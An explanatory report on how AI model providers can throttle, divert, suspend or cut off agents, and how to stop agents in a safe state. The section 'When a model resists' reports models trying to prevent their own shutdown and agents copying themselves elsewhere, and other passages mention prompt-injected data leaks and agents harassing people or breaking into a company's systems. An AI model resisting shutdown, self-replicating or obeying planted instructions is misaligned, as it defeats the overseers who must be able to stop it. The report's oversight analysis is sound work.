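# Remote shutdown of AI agents by their providers: its use for safety and the problem of trust

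## What a provider can switch off, and why it matters to users

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's payment software. Most agents use the internet to reach the AI model that chooses their steps, which runs on computers operated by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That company can stop responding to the agent's requests. A *provider* is a company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. A *cutoff* is any act by which a provider reduces or ends that access, from slowing down an account (throttling) to withdrawing a model from everyone.

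A shutdown affects the *deployer*, the business or person that builds or runs an agent on the provider's model, and the *user*, whoever relies on the agent or holds the account. A provider that can halt a dangerous agent can also halt a legitimate one, whether by mistake, for commercial advantage or because a government requires it. Limits on this power would protect users but could also prevent providers from stopping some harmful agents. Without limits, users who distrust the provider have a reason to move their agents to places where no provider can stop them.

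### How an agent depends on its provider

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of thirty widely used products, included only products that could do most of a task without constant input, make at least three tool calls on their own towards a broadly stated goal, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with new or vaguely worded tasks. An ordinary chatbot does not qualify because it only describes an action and leaves a person to take it.

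Suppose a firm uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The *agent program*, which is ordinary software, sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request, perhaps to look up overdue accounts. The program runs the lookup, then sends the model a new message containing the whole exchange so far and the result. The model returns another request, perhaps to email a customer, and the cycle repeats until it returns a final answer. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Anthropic's own servers run a few of the tools, including web search and code execution, and may run several searches before the program receives a response.

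A job of forty such steps therefore gives the provider about forty occasions to refuse the program its next decision. The program still keeps its *credentials*, the keys and passwords that let it use an email account or a database, and the model's provider usually has no power to revoke them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, relies heavily on this division and lists six places at which someone could halt a running agent. The provider typically controls the model and the servers it runs on. The deployer controls the program's connections to its tools and, sometimes with a cloud company, the server that runs the program. Chip makers, regulators, data centres and utilities control the processors and the electricity supply. A halt at any one of the six can leave activity running at another, and it does not recall emails already sent.

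What a provider can see has the same limits as what it can switch off. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that sees each message to and from its model, and the account behind it, but not the agent's actions in the outside world or the software around it. The people an agent harms see its actions but not their source. In one of the paper's examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The recipient cannot tell which model wrote the messages or which account paid for it.

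Many agents depend on models from a few companies. At the end of 2025, almost all of the thirty products in the index ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues warn that price changes or outages at one provider could affect many products at once. A cutoff could do the same. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses use to automate office work, support only OpenAI's models. If OpenAI ended HubSpot's access, the agents would stop working for businesses that may never have dealt with OpenAI. Nine of the thirty products let the customer choose among providers, which reduces dependence on any one of them.

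### Who can stop what in each form of deployment

How far a provider's power reaches depends on which parts of the agent run on its machines.

| Form of deployment | Who runs the model | Who runs the agent program | What the provider can stop directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hosted by the provider | Provider | Provider | The model's replies, the program and any tools on its servers |
| Customer's agent on the provider's interface | Provider | Customer | The model's replies and any tools on its servers |
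| Model resold by a cloud company | Provider or cloud company, depending on the product | Usually the customer | The model's replies, if it runs the service itself |
| Model installed in a customer's closed network | Customer | Customer | Nothing |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | User | User | Nothing |

A provider has the most control over an agent it hosts. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which the customer defines the task and the tools, and Anthropic runs the rest. The customer can steer or interrupt each run of an agent on a task, called a *session*, and can schedule sessions to start automatically. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which the company can reconstruct a whole run. A provider that hosts the agent can therefore see much more of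 what it is stopping. The customer also has more to lose, because the conversation history, files and outputs are stored on the provider's servers along with the agent.

Some customers want a provider to host their agents but don't want to hand over their data. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic runs the loop that directs the agent, while the tools run on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic can halt the loop, but the customer has to stop any command already running on its own machine.

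Most of the agents at issue use a model on a vendor's servers, the second form in the table. Chocron and colleagues call this the default way to deploy a capable agent, because it spares the operator the cost of running a model and gives immediate access to the strongest ones. Criminals choose it for the same reasons, which is why a cutoff can affect them. The provider can warn the account holder or throttle, suspend or terminate the account, but it cannot shut down the program that calls the model. That program will keep running and may send its requests to another model.

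When a model is sold through another company, the product's name does not reliably show which company can shut off an agent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude models in two ways. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the service and sets the limits on use. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does both, while AWS handles login, permissions and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS describes the same division in its own comparison. A Bedrock customer depends on AWS for each reply, and Anthropic would presumably have to act through its contract with AWS to cut that customer off. A customer of Claude Platform on AWS depends on both companies, because the agent stops if AWS refuses the login or Anthropic refuses to reply. The two services use separate computing capacity, and a customer can use both and switch between them.

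A bank or a defence ministry may want to run a model on a network with no outside connection. The provider then receives no requests, so it cannot stop the model by refusing them. It can still withhold updates and keeps any rights the contract gives it. Perez discusses proposals for processors that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Such processors would restore a remote off switch to these installations, though no current law requires one.

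Even the contract may do little to restrict the use of an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and treated local and open-weight deployment as a gap in coverage, because controls that work through a commercial platform are less effective without one. The gap is narrower in practice because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as Fireworks AI. Like other providers, these companies hold the user's account, see the requests and can refuse them.

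Many products give users their own stop controls. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in twenty of the thirty products. They found none documented for four products that act autonomously, and on some business platforms the customer could only stop every agent at once or take down the whole deployment.

### Targets and motives

Cutoffs differ in scope. The narrowest ends one session and leaves the account alone. Cutting off an account stops every agent that runs on it. This is a *suspension* if the provider can later lift it, or a *ban* if the provider means it to last. Cutting off an organisation affects all its staff and agents, including those not involved in the complaint that prompted it. A provider can also cut off a whole country or region. The broadest cutoff is *model withdrawal*, which removes a model from all its users at once.

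A narrow cutoff affects fewer uninvolved users, but it requires better information, which providers do not always have. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, as a US government order in effect required. Outsiders can also lack the information they need to request a cutoff. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face fought them off without knowing whose they were, so it could not have asked anyone to suspend them.

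Providers cut off agents for four kinds of reasons. The first is *misuse*, where an operator sets out to do harm. For example, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. The second is *malfunction*, where the operator means no harm. Chocron and colleagues give the examples of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests, and a browsing agent that reads a planted instruction on a web page and begins to leak data. The third is *commerce*, which covers unpaid bills, the retirement of old models and, potentially, the wish to hamper a competitor. The fourth is a *legal order*. A cutoff that a provider carries out because a government or another powerful party requires it is called a *coerced cutoff*.

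A provider can refuse to answer for any of these purposes, so the motive is seldom clear from the refusal itself. But the motive matters a great deal to what should happen next. A fraudster gives the provider good reason for a permanent ban. The owner of a hijacked browsing agent needs the agent stopped just as quickly, but then needs an explanation of what happened and a way to get the account back. The provider may find it hard to tell these two cases apart from the model calls alone.

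### Two ways for a stop to go wrong

Perez introduces the problem using the example of an escalator's red stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none of them pressed the marked stop button within their reach. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

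People can also use an emergency stop when nobody needs it. An escalator's stop button takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet, and anyone can press it, including a prankster. For that reason, Washington's transit authority chose for some time not to publicise its buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority ran a campaign about the buttons after McCluskey's death, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes. One rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but the two cities illustrate how making a button more conspicuous can lead to both necessary and unnecessary stops.

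A provider can err by leaving a harmful agent running or by making a *wrongful cutoff*, which hits someone who had not done what the cutoff was meant to stop. Suspending accounts on weaker evidence catches more abusers but also more innocent customers, and waiting for stronger evidence has the opposite effect. Only better evidence reduces both errors. People at the foot of an escalator can see both the hazard and the riders whom a sudden stop would hurt, but a provider acts from a distance and mostly cannot see the work of the customer its mistake harms.

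### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a working shutdown system needs rules for using the switch as well as the switch itself. He asks four questions about any such system: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing).

Stopping an escalator is simple. The whole machine stops, anyone present may stop it, a visible danger is reason enough, and a passer-by knows enough to do it. Stopping an AI agent is harder in every respect. Only part of the system can be stopped, as the six places on Perez's list imply. The provider, the deployer and the companies that run the infrastructure each hold some of the authority, and none of them can stop everything alone. Perez finds that AI laws often leave the regulated company to judge whether the threshold for a stop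 has been crossed, and he adds that a capable agent might tamper with the records used to make that judgment.

His fourth question bears most directly on users. The provider knows the model and the pattern of requests, while the deployer knows what the agent was for. Staufer and colleagues observe that companies running business platforms, such as HubSpot, cannot foresee every use, and that their customers cannot inspect the model. Airlines depend on manufacturers in a similar way, but Perez points out that airlines employ their own engineers and that an independent investigator acts as a check on both parties. He finds no such independent check for AI. A deployer may know why its agent sent ten thousand requests overnight, but that knowledge can prevent a wrongful cutoff only if the provider has some reason to ask for it.

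## How a cutoff reaches a running agent

Providers can restrict the use of a model in many ways without cutting a customer off. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early and detailed account of the options. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, and they wanted companies to prepare ways of restricting a model already in use. They listed five groups of measures: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. A company can combine these measures and trigger them by hand or automatically.

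Small steps are useful because a company whose only option is a full shutdown may put off acting. A full shutdown can break customers' products and send those customers to a competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would be slower to withdraw a model that many products relied on.

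Two invented cases illustrate the framework's reasoning. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on requests so that agents can run without long pauses, and people use them for political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the approved customers connected, but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts too, and withdraws the model from everyone. The cases are not evidence that the measures work, and the framework does not cover open-weight models.

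According to Ansari, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS had each documented at least part of this range by May 2026. Ansari rated the off-switch "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider uses the technology in production. How well each lever works depends on what the provider changes, how quickly the change reaches the agent, and who else shares whatever the provider has restricted.

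### Slower service, fewer tools, weaker models

The mildest measure is a *rate limit*, a cap on the requests an account can send or the *tokens* (short pieces of text) it can use per minute. A lower cap can take effect from the next request. Once a program exceeds it, the provider returns an error, and the program has to wait and try again. Ansari reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while a large customer could send 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens.

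The effect of a cap depends on whether it limits requests or tokens. Suppose an agent and its five *sub-agents*, the helpers to which it hands parts of a job, each call the model every 20 seconds. Together they send 18 requests a minute, well below a cap of 50 requests a minute. A cap of 30,000 tokens a minute could still slow them badly, because it allows an average of only about 1,700 tokens per request, and each request includes the whole exchange so far. Anthropic and OpenAI set such limits for a whole organisation, so one runaway agent can also use up the allowance that the rest of the organisation shares.

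Ansari rated seven ways of enforcing rules on model use against twelve kinds of adversary. Rate limiting, which slows an agent without stopping it, was the only one never rated "inadequate", but six of its twelve ratings were "not applicable" and another four were only "partial".

OpenAI has a related measure that affects one user at a time. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back the reply to a suspect user while it runs further checks. The user starts to receive the text only if the request passes.

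Removing a tool can disable one kind of agent and leave others unaffected. A provider can switch off web search or code execution on its own servers, and an agent that depends on them loses them at its next step. Tools inside the customer's program keep working. Withdrawing a feature affects everyone who uses it, but a provider can do this in stages. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to become read-only on October 31, 2026 and to close a month later.

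A provider can also divert a request to a weaker model. Anthropic's Fable models run behind *classifiers*, automatic filters that flag requests about cyberattacks, dangerous biology and a few other subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's apps send most flagged requests to a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic made these diversions visible in June 2026 after complaints, according to WinBuzzer (2026). The filters also check web pages, files and anything else the model reads, so text written by a stranger can divert a user's agent.

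Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different process for developers who call the model from their own programs. A refusal arrives as a successful response, with no error code, and the field that gives the reason for stopping contains the word "refusal". A program that checks only for errors could treat an empty reply as a finished job. Developers can ask Anthropic to retry refused requests on another model. For about an hour afterwards, requests in that conversation normally go straight to the substitute. Developers have to check the response to see which model answered.

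A diversion affects one conversation and leaves the account alone. Diversions are not used only for safety, since one of the filter's categories covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The company acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this category.

### Ending one session

To end a session on a customer's own agent, the provider has to recognise the next request as part of that session, which can be difficult. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that watches for agents that may have misread their instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. The system can stop a conversation if the developer uses one of three OpenAI features that link each request to the one before. Without them, OpenAI still monitors requests through its newer interface and can send an alert, but does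 not stop the conversation automatically. It does not monitor requests through an older interface, Chat Completions.

The stop can also come late, because the monitor is designed to work alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance. A harmful action may be complete before OpenAI refuses the next request. The refusal ends the conversation, but the customer's program still has to end the work. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending out further actions and not to retry, and warns that an alert recording a successful block "does not confirm that execution stopped".

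No other user loses service when a session is stopped, but the session may be lost permanently. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can sometimes read what the monitor found and let the agent continue. Developers using the programming interface cannot resume a stopped conversation, even though OpenAI says that a flag does not establish that anyone did anything wrong.

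An agent on the provider's own servers should be easier to stop. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a hosted service in which each sub-agent works in its own *thread*, with a separate conversation history, but all of them share files and credentials. The customer can interrupt one thread by naming it, or all of them at once by naming none.

Background work can make an agent harder to stop. An agent can write a *workflow*, a program that runs many agents in the background while the lead agent carries on or ends its turn. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, an interrupt does not end a workflow run, and an attempt to delete the session may fail while a run is open. The company advises customers to message the agent asking it to stop its runs, or to wait for them to finish. This is reasonable for cleaning up after a well-behaved agent, but it is a poor emergency stop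 because it depends on the agent's cooperation. Runs also pause when they reach a spending cap, but the customer has to set the cap when creating the session. Anthropic operates the servers, so it can presumably halt a run without asking the agent.

### Keys, accounts and whole models

A program identifies itself to a provider with an *API key*, a secret string of characters. Revoking the key stops every program that uses it but leaves the account's other keys working. Revocation works better against a leak than against deliberate abuse, because an abuser who still has the account can create another key. According to Anthropic's *API key best practices*, when GitHub, a code-sharing site, finds a Claude key in public code, it notifies Anthropic, which automatically deactivates the key and emails the user. Any of the owner's agents that use the key also stop until the owner gives them a new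 one.

An API key can keep working for minutes after it is revoked. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reported tests by Aikido Security, which created Google keys, deleted them and sent several requests a second until none succeeded. Over ten trials, the median delay was around 16 minutes and the longest about 23, as Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* also reported. Some of Google's servers rejected a deleted key within seconds while others went on accepting it. SC Media reported a four-second delay at AWS in a similar case. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug in May 2026. Aikido deleted the keys as a customer, and a provider may have a faster way to block an account in an emergency.

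Suspending an account or an organisation disables all its keys. OpenAI moves towards this in steps. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score as high risk, mainly in biology and chemistry, the company returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model.

A business can reduce the damage from a cutoff by attaching a *safety identifier*, a code for each of its own users, to every request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity from a user with an identifier, it may suspend that user alone, after warnings and a review by a person. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. Suspending one user can be harsher for that person, because OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier under its biology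 and chemistry checks.

Cloud companies that resell models can suspend other units of access. Vidibor (2025) reported in *AzureOpenAI Error* that Microsoft's cloud blocked an entire "resource", the unit through which a customer reaches the model, during a load test shortly before a product launch.

OpenAI normally announces a model's retirement in advance, by email and on its website, so customers have time to switch. An emergency withdrawal can take effect for every customer at the next request. Naming a substitute model in advance may not help. Anthropic's automatic fallback, for example, responds only when a safety filter refuses a request, so the developer's program has to handle rate limits, overloads and server errors itself. O'Brien and colleagues list more drastic steps: cutting power to the servers, destroying the model's files, and barring the model's return until an independent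 reviewer approves it.

### The hours after a revoked key

In this example, a business's agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one in the cloud. The agent program runs on the business's own server. The agent and its five sub-agents share one API key, and each calls the model every 20 seconds. The program also holds a *token*, which here means a pass to the cloud company's services that is valid for 60 minutes. Earlier in the day, the agent scheduled a job with the cloud company to delete the old records at 2 a.m. At minute zero, just after the program gets a new token, the provider revokes the API key.

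| Part of the work | What happens after minute zero | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| New decisions by the six agents | End within about 20 seconds, once the revocation has reached the provider's servers | The provider, which has done so |
| Actions the model has already requested | The program may still carry them out | The business |
| Copying already under way in the cloud | Continues until it finishes or fails | The business or the cloud company |
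| The cloud token | Works until minute 60 | The cloud company, or the business's administrator |
| The deletion job at 2 a.m. | Runs if it needs no model and has its own permission | The business or the cloud company |

The first row assumes fast revocation. At the median delay in the Google tests, 16 minutes, the six agents could make up to 288 further calls to the model, and each reply might trigger another action. Time also passes before minute zero, while staff assess an alert. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI adopted a new procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Six agents at the same pace make 540 calls in that time.

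The agent program is still running. It may keep retrying, or switch to a second provider if its developer has allowed for that. Closing the window may not stop it either. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that background sessions in Claude Code keep running with no terminal attached. Any ordinary script that has the cloud token can still use it for the rest of the hour.

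The deletion job is the most troublesome because it runs at two in the morning, many hours after the provider acted. The token has expired by then, but that stops the job only if it relied on the token. Cloud schedulers commonly run jobs under their own standing permission. Under such a permission, a job that only deletes files will run in full, even though the agents never finished copying the records. If the job instead restarts the agent, the agent's first call to the model will fail unless someone has given the program a new key.

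Even if the provider had hosted the agent, the cloud company would still have had to cancel the token and the deletion job. Anthropic's hosted service stores credentials in a *vault* separate from the session, and deleting the session leaves the vault in place.

### Who controls the credentials

Control is divided because each service sets its own rules for access. The AI provider issues the key to the model, while the cloud company issues the token for its storage and has no reason to check whether the holder is still in good standing with an AI provider. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without contacting the issuer, so a token can keep working after the decision to cut off its holder. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but require more frequent renewals.

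Software on the deployer's side can close some of it. Okta sells systems that control which services a company's staff and agents may enter. To stop an agent, an administrator disables three things: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that issues its tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but Okta warns that existing ones remain valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them. If the business in the example had used Okta to issue its cloud token and had taken only these three steps at minute zero, the token would still have worked for an hour. Administrators must also take the steps manually. Okta plans automatic triggers but has not released any, and it advises customers who need a quick response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

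MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which targets credentials more directly. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios, which reports the claim, does not report any test of it. Another approach confines the agent from the start. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the chip maker NVIDIA that runs each agent in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of a computer, and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. Quarantine could stop commands still running inside the sandbox, but it would not cancel a job the agent had already placed with an outside scheduler.

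All these tools work only if the deployer wants the agent to stop. A business with a malfunctioning agent will use them as soon as it learns of the problem, so a quick message from the provider may do more good than revoking the key. A criminal deployer will leave everything running, so the companies that issued the other credentials have to act, and they may not know about the provider's decision.

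### When a model resists

In laboratory tests, some models have tried to prevent or delay their own shutdown. Perez argues that such resistance takes effect only through software that people can stop. If a model writes a command to disable a shutdown script, nothing happens until a separate program carries it out, and the person in charge of that program can halt it.

The off switch should be somewhere the agent has no permission to change it, because an agent that can edit its own program, or the script meant to end it, can resist shutdown. The agent can't stop the provider from refusing to reply or the cloud company from revoking a token, but it could ignore a message asking it to end its own background work.

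The distinction shows that a stop is possible in principle, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will manage it in time. An agent with a second API key could start a copy of its program on another machine during the hour its cloud token works. The copy is also ordinary software, but someone has to find it before they can halt it. The provider could still refuse the copy's requests if it recognised the account behind them. It would lose that option if an agent copied a model's files and ran them elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026. Whoever controlled the machine running such a copy would have to stop it.

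## Stopping an agent without damaging the work it was doing

Even when a business halts every part of an agent, the halt itself can cause damage. A good stop leaves the agent in a *safe state*, in which neither the halted system nor whatever it was working on does further harm. Whether an agent reaches a safe state depends on what it was doing when the model's replies stopped.

A provider can cause errors by refusing an agent's next request when the agent is between two steps that belong together. If the agent has paid a supplier but not marked the invoice as paid, the next person to look at the books may pay again. If it has changed a customer's address in the billing system but not in the shipping system, the two records will disagree. Other harms occur no matter when the agent stops. A server it was watching for intruders goes unwatched, and a warehouse it has told to ship an order will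 still ship it. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

### Immediate and controlled stops

Machine builders distinguish between cutting a machine's power and bringing it to rest. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, calls the immediate removal of power a category 0 stop. The motor may then coast for a while unless something mechanical stops it, according to Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*. In a category 1 stop, the power stays on so that the motor can slow itself down. The machine loses power only after this controlled halt, as the robot maker Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains.

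A provider's refusal of an agent's next request is much like a category 0 stop, because it removes the part of the system that could have brought the work to an orderly end. A warning followed by a few more minutes of service is closer to category 1. But unlike a motor, which soon coasts to rest, an agent program can keep retrying or switch to another model for as long as its server runs. A controlled stop also requires working controls, and an agent that has misread its task or been hijacked by a stranger would manage its own shutdown with the same faulty judgment that made the shutdown necessary.

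The order of a shutdown matters in process plants such as refineries because they hold material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Perez explains that closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore fix the sequence in advance. In a common design, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the plant towards a safe state.

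The steps for stopping an agent also have to happen in the right order. In the database migration described earlier, the agent had scheduled a job to delete the old records at 2 a.m. If the agent needs its cloud token to cancel that job, an administrator who revokes the token first has to cancel the job some other way. Cutting the power to a server can also destroy the logs of what the agent had done.

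A chemical plant's operators know what is in the pipes and control the valves. An agent may reconcile invoices in the morning and rewrite code in the afternoon, so its builder has to work out a safe state for each kind of task, and several companies control different parts of the system. An attacker can also take advantage of a slow shutdown. Plants face attacks too. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent's shutdown routine, like its off switch, needs protection from the agent and from anyone who has taken control of it.

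### A train that stopped but was not secured

On the evening of July 5, 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars arrived at Nantes, Quebec, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer parked it for the night on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic and set the hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves. The trade magazine Progressive Railroading reported that the engineer tested them with the locomotive's air brakes still on, which made it seem that the hand brakes could hold the train alone when they could not. The air brakes needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure.

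Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off its electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away, and the train began to roll just before one in the morning. It derailed in the centre of town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, so turning off the engine is only part of the explanation.

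By following the instructions for the hazard in front of them, the firefighters removed what was holding the train. A provider can make the same mistake if it stops an agent whose work is keeping something safe, such as one that watches for fraud or renews the pass that a backup system needs. As with the brake test, a business that tries out its fallback while the model is still answering learns little about whether the fallback works without it.

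The comparison fits best where an agent has scheduled further work or was continuously monitoring something. It does not fit every agent, because gravity acts on any train left on a slope, while many stopped agents leave behind only unfinished files, which do nothing until someone uses them. After the disaster, Canada's transport ministry ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of unattended locomotives and to stop leaving loaded trains of dangerous goods unattended on main track. Perez points out that such rules concern how to secure a train once it has stopped. For an agent, the equivalent is to cancel its scheduled jobs, revoke its passes and give any monitoring to someone else.

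### What the EU's stop button requires

The European Union's AI Act requires something of this kind for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14(4)(e), as published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button, or something equivalent, that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The supplier must make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate".

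The Act does not define a safe state. Perez adds that it sets no order for the steps of a shutdown and does not list what must survive one. A deployer must suspend its own use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But the Act does not specify who may order someone to press the stop button, or on what evidence, and it gives no public authority the power to do so. It also does not specify who may let the system resume work, or on what conditions.

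Broad wording has some merit, because a safe state for a medical device differs from one for a credit-scoring program. Technical standards may eventually supply the detail, but other industries have settled these questions in law. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". It lifted the ban in 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

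The Act does even less about a remote cutoff. It defines the "provider" of a high-risk system as the company that puts the system on the market, which may be the agent's builder and not the company that runs the model. Article 14 gives the people overseeing the system the ability to stop it, but does not require a model company to wait for someone else's agent to reach a safe state before refusing its requests. Another article requires the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but Perez finds nothing in it about their obligations to each other during a stop.

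None of this applies yet. The duty was to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly beforehand, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement (National Law Review's examples), and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agent that only copies a shop's customer records would probably never count as high-risk.

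### Cut off after 6,200 records

This version of the migration example has one agent and 10,000 customer records. The agent copies 200 records a minute from the old database to the new one, and after each batch the model sends the program a request to log it. The job that deletes the old records is still due at 2 a.m. After 31 minutes, the provider decides to stop the agent. The new database holds 6,200 records, but the log shows only 6,000 because the model has not yet sent the request for the latest entry.

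| Type of stop | State of the work | What an attacker controlling the agent could do | What the builder must have prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant cutoff | 3,800 records not copied, 200 copied but not logged, deletion still due | Use passes and commands the program already has, but get no new decisions from this model | A log the program can read without the model, copying that is safe to repeat, and a deletion job that checks for all 10,000 records first |
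| Ten minutes to finish and save | As few as 1,800 records not copied, with the log corrected and the deletion cancelled if the agent uses the time well | Steal records, create new passes, schedule jobs or erase evidence | A program that recognises the warning and runs a tested shutdown routine |
| Read-only access | 3,800 records not copied; the agent can find the 200 missing from the log but cannot cancel the deletion | Read all the records and perhaps send them elsewhere, but not alter them | Separate passes for reading and writing, a block on sending data out, and a person who can cancel the deletion |

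Without preparation, the instant cutoff could destroy 3,800 customer records at 2 a.m. The copying would take another 19 minutes, longer than the ten-minute period allows, so the agent would do better to finish its current batch, correct the log and cancel the deletion. A provider that only keeps answering cannot be sure that the agent will do this instead of copying as many records as it can.

A ten-minute warning also gives an attacker time to steal data. At the agent's pace, an attacker could take 2,000 records in that time, and a program that can export the whole database at once might take all 10,000. The attacker would also know from the warning to hurry. Read-only access prevents sabotage but allows the same theft. The model's provider usually cannot impose it because it does not control access to the database, though a provider that hosts the agent could remove the tools that make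 changes.

The right kind of stop therefore depends on the reason for it. Suspected theft calls for an instant cutoff. A provider retiring an old model faces no emergency and can give customers much longer than ten minutes. A business that suspects the agent made an honest mistake may prefer to restrict it to read-only access, so that it can help find the damage. Malfunctions are harder to handle because a few more minutes could let the agent either repair its work or make it worse, and the provider often cannot tell a malfunction from an attack.

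For this reason, a builder should plan for an instant cutoff. In the prepared version of the example, the program restarts from record 6,001 and copies 200 records again without creating duplicates. The deletion job finds 6,200 records instead of 10,000 and does not run. The business loses some time but no data. The same preparation protects it from an ordinary outage, which may come without warning. A winding-down period still helps with work that nobody can resume later, such as monitoring a patient. For that work, the builder needs a substitute ready to take over.

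### Preparing an agent to be stopped

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of progress from which a job can restart. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that must be repeated, but writing them takes time. In the migration, a checkpoint every 200 records means rechecking at most one batch, while a checkpoint every 2,000 could mean rechecking ten. Repeating a payment is more serious than repeating a copy, so the program should give each payment a unique reference number so that the bank's software can reject duplicates.

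The log should show what the program is about to do as well as what it has done. If it shows a planned payment but no result, the next person knows to check whether the payment went through. The program should write these entries without being asked by the model, because it can still do so after the model has stopped answering. Irreversible steps should come last, after a check that everything before them has worked.

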